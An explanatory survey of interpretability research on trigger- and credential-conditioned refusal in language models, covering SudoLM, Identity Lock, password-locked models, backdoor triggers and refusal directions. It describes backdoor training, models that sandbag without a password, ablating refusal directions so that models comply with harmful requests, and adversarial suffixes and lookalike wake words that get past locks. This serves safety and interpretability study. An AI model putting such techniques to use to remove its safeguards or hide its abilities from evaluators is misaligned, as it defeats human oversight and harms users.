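# How language models internally implement refusal and compliance that depend on a trigger or credential

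## What is trigger-conditioned refusal, and how is it studied inside a model?

Trigger-conditioned refusal is behaviour in which a language model refuses or fulfils certain requests depending on a marker in its input, such as a password, a key or a line stating the user's role. Conventional safety training gives a model one policy for everyone, so a pharmacist and a teenager who ask the same question about a drug get the same refusal. Some researchers instead use credential conditioning, which trains a model to answer restricted requests only when a credential is present. A credential is one kind of trigger, which is any feature of the input that switches a model from one trained behaviour to another.

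In *SudoLM*, for example, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to reserve medical advice for users who hold a key. The key is a string of ten random tokens (the fragments into which a model's software splits text) placed in the system prompt, the instructions that precede the user's message. One user asked whether to worry that their teeth felt rough after a whitening treatment. With the key, the model discussed dehydrated enamel and ways to reduce sensitivity, but without it, the model apologised and told the user to consult professionals. The question and the weights were the same both times, so the difference came from how the network processed the key.

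### Four prompts and a conjunction

That pair of prompts leaves a good deal open. A model that refused every question without the key would have passed the same test. To see what training has put in place, one needs four prompts:

| | Credential present | Credential absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary request** | Answer | Answer |
| **Restricted request** | Answer | Refuse |

Liu and colleagues score their model on this grid and count refusing an ordinary question as an error, with or without the key. The model should refuse in only one cell, so it has to compute the conjunction of two conditions, that the question is restricted and that the key is missing.

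A conjunction of this sort takes little computation. Let *r* be 1 for a restricted request and 0 for an ordinary one, and let *c* be 1 when the credential is present and 0 when it is absent. Then *r* − *c* equals 1 in the refusing cell and 0 or −1 in the other three, so a threshold at one half reproduces the grid. Training could therefore succeed while adding very little to the model, because the credential would only have to reduce some quantity that already drives refusal. Training could also build a new switch alongside the existing refusal mechanism, or the credential could change how the network represents the request, so that it no longer represents a restricted question as restricted. All three mechanisms would produce identical outputs in the four cells.

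The central question is whether credential conditioning is a separate mechanism from general refusal or is entangled with it. An engineer could detect and remove a separate mechanism while leaving general refusal and other abilities intact, and a monitor could track it specifically. An entangled mechanism would share components or directions with general refusal, so changing one would change the other, and a monitor would have trouble distinguishing an accepted credential from any other reason for not refusing.

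The grid also provides controls for answering this question. Adding the key to a restricted request changes both the input and the behaviour, while adding it to an ordinary request changes only the input. An internal difference that appears in both rows therefore probably reflects recognition of the string rather than permission. Comparing the two requests in the credentialed column helps isolate the effect of topic, because the topic changes but the model answers both.

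### A credential is a trigger that someone has declared

Liu and colleagues describe their key as "designed as a backdoor trigger". A backdoor is a trigger-dependent behaviour that someone has put into a model, usually without its users' knowledge, and it is trained in much the same way as a credential. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025), which proposes access control with several keys, includes each training request twice, once with a key and the proper answer and once with no key and a marker that means "blocked". The keys are ordinary strings, which the tokenizer splits into pieces already in its vocabulary. An attacker who poisons training data sets up the same kind of contrast. In both cases, the network learns that a pattern of tokens predicts a change in the correct output, whether or not the pattern is documented for users.

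Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* that any trigger-conditioned output poses the same computational problem: the model must detect the trigger, carry a signal through the intermediate layers and redirect the output at the end. They studied Gaperon-8B, a French-English model whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during pre-training, so that nine tokens of Latin switch its output from English to French.

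A credential resembles a backdoor trigger only in part. The owner of a credentialed model knows the string and can run all four prompts, while someone who suspects an unknown backdoor cannot run the prompts that contain the trigger. The computations may also differ in part. The Latin phrase works on whatever English text comes before it, but the model has to combine a credential with the topic of the request. Findings about backdoors should therefore transfer best to how a model recognizes a credential and passes that information along, and less surely to how the credential affects refusal.

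Commercial access tiers may not use a learned credential. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, the two shared one underlying model, and separate classifiers stopped it from responding to certain requests from general users. The experiments on credentials and backdoors mostly use open-weight models that researchers deliberately altered, and they do not cover separate classifiers of this kind.

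### The parts of a transformer that matter here

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Gaperon-8B has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying networks' internals, write the update at layer ℓ as

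$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where *h* is the residual stream and *h′* is the stream just after the attention step. (They leave out a rescaling operation that complicates the sum slightly.)

The two added terms come from attention and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block. Attention consists of many heads running in parallel. Each head computes how much weight to give every earlier position and copies in a weighted mixture of information from those positions. The MLP block applies a nonlinear transformation to one position at a time, so a key at the top of the prompt can affect the answer only if attention heads carry information forward from it.

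Most experiments look at the last prompt token. Each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions, so only the last has access to the whole prompt. From the final vector at that position, the model computes a score, or logit, for every possible next token, so this is where it chooses between opening with an apology and opening with an answer. The conjunction may form at an earlier position, though. In the dental example, the key comes before the question, so attention heads at the question's tokens could already have used it.

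The components add their outputs together, so a researcher can isolate what one head or block contributes and delete or replace it. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identified behaviour.

### Information that is present and information that is used

Of the available tools, the linear probe takes the least compute. Researchers collect activations (the model's internal vectors) from prompts with known labels, say with and without a credential, and fit a direction *w* so that the score *w·h* + *b* separates the two groups. They often report the result as AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose two credentialed prompts score 0.9 and 0.4 and two uncredentialed ones score 0.6 and 0.1. Three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

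A good probe score shows that the information is present in the activation, but not that any later layer uses it. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, reports how four open-weight models responded to politically sensitive questions in Chinese. Qwen2.5-7B produced propaganda in 94 per cent of cases, GLM-4-9B gave accurate answers in 88 per cent, and Phi-4-mini most often evaded. Although the models behaved so differently, linear probes could read political sensitivity from all four with accuracies between 93.8 and 99.0 per cent.

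Those accuracies are informative only because Frank tested each probe on a category of question that it had not seen in training. Probes fitted to randomly shuffled labels fell to chance under this test, but could also reach 100 per cent without it.

Permissions can also be detected in a model's activations. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the same query under different permissions produced distinguishable clusters of activations, mainly in a few middle-to-late layers, though a linear boundary could not separate them perfectly. This is evidence only that information about the permission is present, and it is fairly weak evidence because the permission is part of the prompt, so some trace of it would be expected.

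Probes can also miss a signal that is present. Kulumba and colleagues trained probes to tell French from English in Gaperon-8B, and between layers 17 and 26 those probes classified the triggered prompts as English. But overwriting the vector at the last position in any layer nearly eliminated the switch to French, so the signal was passing through that position in every layer. The probes had learned to separate French from English, not triggered prompts from untriggered ones, and a low probe score rules out only the pattern the probe was trained to find.

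### Patching and ablation

To show that a model uses some information, one has to interfere with it. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another and measures how far the output moves. Kulumba and colleagues express the effect as a percentage recovery:

$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}} \times 100$$

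LD is a logit difference, in their case the average score of French words minus that of English words. For a credential, it could be the logit of a token that opens an answer minus the logit of one that opens a refusal. Suppose a restricted request gives LD = 4 with the key (the clean run) and −6 without it (the corrupt run). A researcher copies one layer's activation from the clean run into the corrupt run, and LD rises to −1. Recovery is (−1 − (−6)) / (4 − (−6)), or 50 per cent. The model would still favour refusing because LD is below zero, so a sizeable recovery can occur without a visible change in behaviour.

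Copying in this direction tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying from the corrupt run into the clean one tests whether the component is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two tests are not symmetric, and their example of an AND gate fits the grid closely. Suppose component A signals "restricted", B signals "no credential", and C produces a refusal only when it receives both signals. The clean run is an uncredentialed restricted request, and the corrupt run is a credentialed ordinary one. Patching A alone into the corrupt run does nothing because B's signal is still missing, and patching B alone does nothing because A's is. Only patching C restores the refusal. In the other direction, patching any of the three into the clean run stops the refusal. An experimenter who ran only the first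 test would therefore find C but miss A and B.

The choice of prompts matters just as much, because patching detects only what differs between them. If both requests are restricted and only the key changes, component A behaves identically in the two runs and patching does not detect it. The corrupted run also has to produce coherent text. Kulumba and colleagues first corrupted the trigger with random noise, and the model produced garbled text in six of ten test cases. When they replaced the trigger with common English words instead, recovery at layer 3 rose from 1 per cent to 47 per cent, though it hardly changed at the later layers they compared.

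Ablation overwrites a component's output with zeros, or with its average over many prompts, to see which behaviour is lost. It is less precise than patching. If a head carries the topic, the language and the credential together, ablation removes all three, while patching between prompts that differ in only one of them changes only that one. Both methods can understate a component's role when other components compensate for it. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that this compensation restores about 70 per cent of the lost effect.

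### Steering and sparse autoencoders

Steering adds a chosen direction *v* to the residual stream, replacing *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength. Researchers usually find *v* by subtracting the average activation on one group of prompts from the average on another. The refusal direction, for instance, is the average on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. If adding *v* makes a model refuse, then adding *v* is sufficient for refusal, but a missing credential may normally cause refusal through a different mechanism. Barez and colleagues warn that a steering vector can change several features at once, or produce the behaviour through a pathway the researcher did not intend.

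Probes and steering both require the researcher to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, starts from the activations and looks for recurring parts. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - D(z)\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

where *z* lists how strongly each feature is active and *D* rebuilds the activation from that list. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once. In a credentialed model one might hope to find a feature for the key and another for medical questions. Any such label is a guess until someone ablates or steers the feature and the behaviour changes as predicted, and a dictionary trained from a different random start may divide the activation differently.

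### Checking the output

A change in logits may not change what the model writes, so the output has to be measured too. The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test prompts on which the unwanted target behaviour appears. The three-word Latin trigger in Gaperon-8B succeeds on 98.9 per cent of prompts in its original word order and on 69.8 per cent when the words are reversed. For a credentialed model, the corresponding figure would be the share of restricted requests it answers without a valid key.

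Weakening a model's internal refusal signal may not change how often it refuses by much. In Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, Frank found that removing one attention head weakened the refusal signal from two of the three later heads tested. A wider intervention on groups of heads in the same model lowered refusals from 30 out of 30 to 29.

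## How is a model trained to answer only when a credential is present?

Methods for training a model to require a credential differ most in what they teach the model to do when the credential is missing, and in whether the training data includes wrong credentials. Both choices affect what the network has to compute.

### Rewarding an answer with the key and a refusal without it

For SudoLM, Liu and colleagues use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to one prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. The preferred response follows the four-cell grid: a refusal for a restricted ("privileged") question without the key λ, and a helpful answer in every other case, including all ordinary ("public") questions. The objective has two parts:

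$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SUDO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{priv}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{pub}}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{priv}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[s(y_w) - s(y_l)]\big), \qquad s(y) = \log f_\theta(y \mid \lambda, x) - \log f_{\text{ref}}(y \mid \lambda, x)$$

Here *x* is the question, *y<sub>w</sub>* the preferred response and *y<sub>l</sub>* the rejected one. The model in training is *f<sub>θ</sub>*, *f*<sub>ref</sub> is the reference model it started from, σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The public loss has the same form without λ. The shift *s* is how much training has changed the log-probability of a response. At the start both shifts are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Once β times the gap between them reaches 2, the loss is about 0.13. The loss depends only on this gap, so training can make the answer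 more likely or the apology less likely, whichever takes the smaller change.

As written, the privileged loss covers only prompts that contain the key. The model learns to refuse from training data that also includes restricted questions without a key, with the two responses swapped.

Liu and colleagues trained Llama 2 (7B and 13B) and Llama 3 8B on two tasks. One locked medical advice, using about 7,320 exchanges from an online forum. The other used question sets about 200 invented authors. The models first memorised the whole set, and training then locked the questions about a tenth of the authors. On the medical task, Llama 3 answered every question it should have. Its precision was 99.67 per cent, which implies that it answered roughly one locked question in 200 without the key. Its score on the MMLU exam, a test of general knowledge, fell slightly, from 65.2 before training to 63.9 after.

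The lock on questions about invented authors was weaker than the headline scores suggest. Precision for Llama 3 was 98.88 per cent, but 4,000 of the 4,400 test prompts called for an answer, so even a fair number of leaks lowers precision only slightly. By calculation from the published scores, Llama 3 answered about 43 of the 400 locked questions without the key, Llama 2 7B about 69 and Llama 2 13B about 5. A lock on a broad topic may be easier to learn than one on twenty particular people, an arbitrary set distinguished by little but their names.

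Su, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Identity Lock*, drop the distinction between restricted and ordinary questions and lock the whole model. They have in mind a company that fine-tunes a commercial model through an API and fears that its access details will leak. In 90 per cent of the training examples they put the wake words "Hey! SylphicMind!" before the question and keep the correct answer. In the other 10 per cent they leave the question alone and replace the answer with "Sorry, I don't know." The loss adds the two tasks together:

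$$\mathbb{E}_{(t \oplus x,\, y) \in D_{\text{lock}}}\, \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(t \oplus x), y) + \mathbb{E}_{(x,\, y_{\text{no}}) \in D_{\text{refusal}}}\, \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x), y_{\text{no}})$$

where *t* is the wake phrase, ⊕ joins it to the question and *y*<sub>no</sub> is the fixed refusal. With no ordinary questions that the model must answer for everyone, the four-cell grid shrinks to one row. The network has to register the phrase but never has to combine it with the topic, so a successful wake-word lock is poor evidence about how a model computes the conjunction.

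When given the wake words, six open-weight models answered nearly every question in most tests. The lowest rate was 84 per cent, for Mistral-7B on one set of multiple-choice questions. Without the wake words, most models answered under 5 per cent of questions, though GLM-4-9B answered 14 per cent of one set. Su and colleagues also locked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini through its commercial fine-tuning service. Without the wake words, it answered 1 per cent of multiple-choice questions but 19 per cent of medical dialogues.

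### Withholding ability instead of refusing

A model can also keep a secret by doing badly. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, wanted test cases for a worry about safety evaluations, that a model might have a dangerous ability and not show it. They trained models on

$$D_{\text{lock}} = \{(x, y) : y \sim \pi^{\text{weak}}(x)\} \cup \{(\text{pwd} + x + \text{pwd},\; y) : y \sim \pi^{\text{strong}}(x)\}$$

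A policy π is a source of responses. The model imitates a strong policy when the password is present and a weak one otherwise. For programming problems, the strong policy was DeepSeek-Coder 7B fine-tuned on solutions from GPT-4, and the weak policy was Pythia-1B, a much smaller model that had learned to attempt the same problems but mostly failed. Without the password, the locked model therefore writes a poor program, whereas a SudoLM model would output an apology. Greenblatt and colleagues built similar locks for mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining faults in code.

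The lock spread to subject areas left out of the locking data. Giving each area its own password worked less well. Compared with using one shared password, the models did better when the password was missing and worse when it was present, especially when the areas were hard to tell apart, as with mathematics problems sorted by difficulty. Separate passwords require the model to match the password to the topic, so this is some evidence that the matching is the harder part to learn.

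### Wrong, partial and leaked credentials

Whether a model learns the exact credential or something looser depends a good deal on the wrong credentials it meets in training. IdentityLock's training data contain none, and it shows. Su and colleagues locked one model with an ordinary English word and another with a coined name, then tried substitutes:

| Substitute | Questions answered, lock "Vivid" | Questions answered, lock "SylphicMind" |
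|---|---|---|
| Near-synonyms | 99.8–100% (Bright, Lively, Vibrant) | 99.8% (EtherealMind); 0.2% (AiryIntellect, SpiritConsciousness) |
| "Echo" | 17.3% | 0% |
| "Spark" | 33.1% | 0% |
| Random characters | 3.5% | 0% |

The first model had learned something close to the meaning of "vivid", and one lookalike name unlocked the second model almost as well as the real name. A monitor that searched prompts for the exact wake word would miss all of these substitutes.

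Greenblatt and colleagues put wrong passwords into 80 per cent of the weak examples, so that a model trained on the mixture could not succeed by treating any odd preamble as a password. The real password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", and the decoys included "Password: 1234", chess openings and bland remarks about the questions being difficult.

Liu and colleagues tested SudoLM with ten random keys at each of three lengths (5, 10 and 20 tokens), and the models refused every time. They conclude that the model requires an exact match, but random strings share almost nothing with the key. A key with nine of its ten tokens right would be a much harder test. The models also sometimes answered questions about the invented authors with no key at all, which is hard to reconcile with their refusing every random key. Perhaps gibberish in the system prompt itself makes a refusal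 more likely. The key's position also matters, since a version trained with the key in the user's message treated the key as text in several languages and tried to decipher it.

None of this helps once the real credential leaks, because the network receives the same tokens whoever types them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this risk and rely on careful key management to address it, but their key is fixed, which makes it awkward to replace. Su and colleagues point out that a thief who sets up a rival service would have to keep addressing the model by its owner's name. This offers some deterrence but does not prevent the thief from using the model.

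### Roles and written permissions

A role marker need not be secret. In the scheme of Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, trusted software adds a line such as "Position: CEO" before each request, and the model should behave as follows:

$$P_{\text{RoleLLM}}(y \mid x, r) = \begin{cases} P(y \mid x, r), & x \in \mathcal{A}(r) \\ \delta_{\text{deny}}(y), & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

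The set 𝒜(*r*) contains every request permitted for role *r*, including those it inherits from the roles beneath it, and δ<sub>deny</sub> assigns all the probability to a refusal. Because a role now permits some requests and not others, the network has to compare the role with the request. It is no longer enough to subtract a single "credential present" signal from a single "restricted" signal, as it was for SudoLM's grid.

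Almheiri and colleagues fine-tuned six open-weight models to write full answers, using two imaginary organisations of 20 roles. They turned each request into four training examples. Two showed an answer, given to the lowest role with permission and to its immediate superior. The other two showed a refusal, given to a subordinate (or someone in another branch) and to an invented outsider. The results were much worse than SudoLM's. On a relabelled public dataset, Llama 3.1 8B answered 26 per cent of the requests it should have refused and refused 20 per cent of those it should have answered.

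Most of the models refused outsiders at least 95 per cent of the time. They refused real roles that lacked permission in only 50 to 76 per cent of cases, and corrupted role strings, such as "1..2" for "1.2", in 40 to 67 per cent. A version of Llama 3.2 3B that only outputs a grant-or-deny decision resisted 70 per cent of prompts in which users claimed more authority than they had, such as "I'm authorized as CEO to ask this". After training on similar attempts, it resisted 87 per cent.

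In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that turn questions into SQL, the language of database queries, follow access permissions. The prompt lists the tables and columns each user may read, so a conventional program can work out the correct decision. They compared three designs: prompting one model to decide and write the query, having a second model check the first one's query, and fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The table gives the F1 score for refusals, which combines the share of refusals that were correct with the share of forbidden requests that the system refused. The prompted and two-step systems saw no worked examples, and fine-tuning used only the Spider databases.

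| Model | Databases | Prompting | Two-step check | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Spider | 0.599 | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| Mistral-7B | BIRD | 0.552 | 0.816 | 0.663 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Spider | 0.713 | 0.871 | 0.878 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BIRD | 0.633 | 0.839 | 0.646 |

Fine-tuning performed best on the databases used in training, but it lost most of its lead over prompting on the others, which have longer policies. The fine-tuned Mistral let through 8 per cent of forbidden requests under the shortest policies and 40 per cent under the longest. For the two-step check, the rate rose from 5.5 to 33 per cent. The check's performance also depends heavily on which model does the checking. Mistral-7B refused so many legitimate queries that precision on Spider fell to about one half.

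Smaller models sometimes began with "Access Denied" and then wrote the forbidden query anyway. A measurement taken at the first token of the response can therefore miss a leak. Klisura and colleagues infer that the model had recognised the violation internally, though they examined only outputs.

### A deployed case of tiered access

A developer can also build tiered access around a model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), which announced their successors on 9 November, again describes a single model underlying both. Fable is open to all users and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos through verification programmes. Most applications send flagged cybersecurity queries to Claude Opus 4.8 and flagged biology queries to Claude Opus 5, according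 to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*.

When a Fable user asks a sensitive question, a separate, weaker model writes the answer, so the effect for the user is a little like a password lock. Anthropic attributes the difference between the two tiers to safeguards, routing and verified access. Neither page mentions a key in the prompt or a trigger in the weights, and the existence of two tiers is not evidence of either.

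### Why the recipe matters for the mechanism

Most of SudoLM's medical refusals open with some form of "I'm really sorry, but I can't assist with that", which is close to what a safety-trained chat model already produces when it declines a harmful request. DPO rewards any change that widens the gap between the preferred and rejected responses, and connecting "medical question, no key" to the existing refusal mechanism looks like a smaller change than building a second one. Training may therefore reuse the existing mechanism, but Liu and colleagues did not look inside their models to check.

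Klisura and colleagues fine-tuned with added weights that altered only the attention heads, not the MLP blocks. This was enough to make refusals fairly reliable on familiar databases, which gives modest support to the idea that credential-dependent refusal can rely largely on components the model already has.

The wording of the target refusal could also matter. A model trained to say "Sorry, I don't know" might use the same internal process it normally uses when it lacks an answer. A model trained to output a fixed string such as "Access Denied" might learn little more than to print that string. An automatic grader could count both as refusals even if the models work differently inside.

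Password locking does not train the network to refuse, because no training example contains a refusal. Without the password, the model must still attempt the task but get it wrong as a weaker model would. Where in the network this happens is a separate question. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that their models may "hard-code a simple conditional policy", unlike a model that hides an ability for a more complicated reason.

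A researcher could test the two accounts by disabling general refusal in both kinds of model. If SudoLM uses the same mechanism as general refusal, it should start giving medical advice without the key, while a password-locked model should keep writing bad code. To run this test, the researcher would need to know how a model represents ordinary refusal.

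## Is refusal controlled by a single direction?

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known account of ordinary refusal in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. In each of 13 open-weight chat models, from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, they found a direction in the residual stream that controlled refusal. Removing it made the model answer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Later experiments have confirmed this result but also found many other directions with much the same effect, and some refusals that this direction barely influences.

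### Finding the direction

The method starts with 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. For each layer ℓ and token position *i*, it averages the residual stream over each set and subtracts one average from the other:

$$r_i^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(\ell)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(\ell)}(t)$$

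Here *x*(*t*) is the residual stream when the model reads prompt *t*. The positions are those of the fixed chat-template tokens between the end of the user's text and the start of the reply.

This yields one candidate for every layer and position. Arditi and colleagues tested each on 64 further prompts and kept the one whose removal most reduced the odds of refusal on harmful requests. Adding the direction also had to make refusal more likely than not on harmless requests, and removing it had to leave the model's predictions on those requests almost unchanged. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction may mainly represent the word "I", which opens many refusals. Removing such a direction would block the word without affecting whatever led to it. The chosen direction came from layer 12 of 32 in Llama 3 8B and layer 62 of 80 in Qwen 72B, and in nine of the 13 models it came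 from the last token position.

Ablating a direction means subtracting an activation's projection onto it:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r}$$

where *r̂* is *r* scaled to length 1. Take a model with only two dimensions, and suppose the average harmful activation is *h* = (2, 1) and the average harmless one is (1.4, 0.2). The difference is *r* = (0.6, 0.8), which already has length 1. The projection of *h* is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0, so the ablated vector is (2, 1) − 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The harmless average has a projection of 1.0, and ablation moves it to (0.8, −0.6) as well. Later layers can no longer tell the two averages apart. Adding *r* to the harmless average instead moves it to (2, 1), exactly where the harmful one was.

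In a real model, individual prompts scatter around these averages and differ in thousands of other dimensions. Arditi and colleagues ablated the direction at every layer and token position so that no component could write it back. When they added the direction instead, they did so at only one layer.

### What the interventions changed

The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, and ablating the direction sharply reduced those refusals. On another benchmark, HarmBench, three Qwen models gave harmful answers to between 7 and 10 per cent of requests before ablation and between 78 and 84 per cent afterwards. The models mostly kept their other abilities. Scores on the MMLU exam stayed within two points in all 13 models, though scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common falsehoods, fell by between 1.0 and 5.9 points. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey,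 Dras and Naseem, 2026) repeated the ablation on Llama 3.1 8B and found that refusals of harmful requests fell from 68 to 20 per cent, while refusals of harmless ones stayed at zero.

The evidence from adding the direction is more uneven. Arditi and colleagues scored candidate directions by the log-odds that a reply would begin like a refusal, where zero means even odds. With the direction added, the average score on harmless validation prompts was 7.7 for Llama 3 8B but only 0.13 for Llama 3 70B.

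It is also unclear what the direction represents. With it added, Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The model seems to have treated the request as harmful rather than simply refusing it. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger", and later experiments separate harmfulness from refusal.

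### Cones of refusal directions

Showing that one direction controls refusal does not rule out others. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, went looking for them. Instead of averaging activations, they started from a random vector *r* and adjusted it by gradient descent to reduce a loss with three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{\text{abl}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{abl}} + \lambda_{\text{add}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{add}} + \lambda_{\text{ret}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{ret}}$$

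The ablation loss is low when the model answers harmful requests with *r* removed, and the addition loss is low when it refuses harmless requests with *r* added. The retain loss penalises any change that removing *r* makes to the model's output on harmless requests. The λ values set the weight of each loss.

They then trained several perpendicular unit vectors *b*<sub>1</sub>, …, *b*<sub>n</sub> together, and required every mixture with non-negative weights to work as well:

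$$\mathcal{R}_n = \Big\{\textstyle\sum_i \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

A set like this is a cone. With two vectors at right angles, it is the quarter-plane between them. The weights cannot be negative, because reversing a refusal direction would weaken refusal. Each training step computes the loss on the vectors themselves and on random directions from inside the cone.

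Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. They tested each cone by ablating 256 directions sampled at random from it. The weakest directions were less effective in higher-dimensional cones, particularly in small models, and Gemma 2 2B gained nothing from more than four dimensions. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger (2026) also found multi-dimensional refusal subspaces in Qwen 3 reasoning models.

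Two perpendicular directions can still affect the same mechanism. Removing one direction from an activation doesn't change the activation's projection onto the other at that layer, but the next layer applies a nonlinear function to the whole activation and may then write less of the other direction. Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction and found that ablating either one weakened the other in later layers.

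They therefore proposed a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions λ and μ pass if, at every layer,

$$\cos(x, \lambda) = \cos(x_{\text{abl}(\mu)}, \lambda) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(x, \mu) = \cos(x_{\text{abl}(\lambda)}, \mu),$$

where *x*<sub>abl(μ)</sub> is the activation when μ has been ablated throughout the model. In words, removing one direction must not change how strongly the activations express the other. With a penalty for violating this condition, the search still found several directions whose removal broke refusal on a good share of prompts, though each new one was less effective than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more of them together worked better than ablating the difference-in-means direction. Combining difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no such gain. This is better evidence for several mechanisms than the cones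 are, since it shows that the directions contribute separately.

Wollschläger and colleagues produced the target answers and refusals for training by intervening on the original difference-in-means direction, so every new direction was trained to reproduce the same behaviour. Gradient search finds directions that can control refusal, whether or not the model normally uses them. But they also showed that text in the prompt can influence one of the independent directions. Adversarial suffixes optimised to suppress it got past refusal 36 per cent of the time.

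### Eleven kinds of refusal

All of this concerns harmful requests, but models also refuse for other reasons. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Six involve safety or content policy, such as refusals to produce hate speech, help with crimes or give unqualified professional advice. Two cover requests that exceed the model's abilities or treat it as a human, and two cover requests too incomplete or ambiguous to answer. The last is over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless request that resembles a dangerous one.

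The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. These are some of the values for Gemma:

| Kinds of refusal | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Help with crimes / hate speech | 0.92 |
| Unsupported request / indeterminate request | 0.80 |
| General safety / professional advice | 0.51 |
| General safety / unsupported request | 0.30 |
| General safety / incomplete request | 0.13 |
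| Over-refusal / incomplete request | −0.06 |

When prompts were resampled within a single category, the resulting directions had average cosines of about 0.96 or more, so sampling noise does not explain the gaps. Subject matter and wording may explain part of them, because a difference of means reflects every average difference between two sets of prompts. Maskey and colleagues found a similar partial overlap in Llama 3.1 8B, with a cosine of 0.41 between the directions for mistaken and justified refusals.

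Even a cosine of 0.5 means that two directions have a great deal in common. *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026) notes that two unrelated directions in 3,584 dimensions are nearly perpendicular by default, with a cosine typically around 1/√3584, or 0.017. The true baseline is higher because real activations do not spread evenly in all directions, but 0.5 is still well above it.

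Joad and colleagues next added each direction at increasing strengths. Nearly all of them produced the same trade-off, in which the model refused more harmless requests as it refused more harmful ones. In Gemma, adding the direction for help with crimes at strength 30 made the model refuse 98 per cent of harmful requests and 66 per cent of harmless ones. The direction for requests that treat the model as human had to be added at strength 60 to produce almost the same rates, 100 and 66 per cent. One exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen, which left both rates close to the 50 per cent starting rate fixed by the test set.

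The kind of refusal did change. When Joad and colleagues asked Gemma how to steal money from an old lady, the "human" direction made it reply that it was an AI and incapable of stealing. The direction for incomplete requests made it reply that it could not understand the question.

Ablation separated the kinds of refusal more clearly. With a safety direction removed, Gemma still refused between 0 and 15 per cent of the safety and policy prompts it had refused before, compared with between 34 and 45 per cent of the incomplete, indeterminate, unsupported and "human" requests. The results depended heavily on which prompts were used to compute the direction. One direction computed from the WildGuardMix dataset reversed 1.8 per cent of Gemma's refusals across all categories, while another, computed from a different selection of the same dataset, reversed 75.8 per cent. When ablation fails to stop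 refusals, the cause may therefore be just a poor choice of direction.

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to see what the 11 directions share. For each kind of refusal, they ranked 16,384 features by how much more often each was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones, and kept the top 1,000. At each of three layers in Gemma, between 878 and 893 features appeared on all 11 lists. Other features appeared on only a few lists and matched particular styles or domains, such as legal disclaimers. Steering with an average of just ten features per category reproduced the familiar trade-off.

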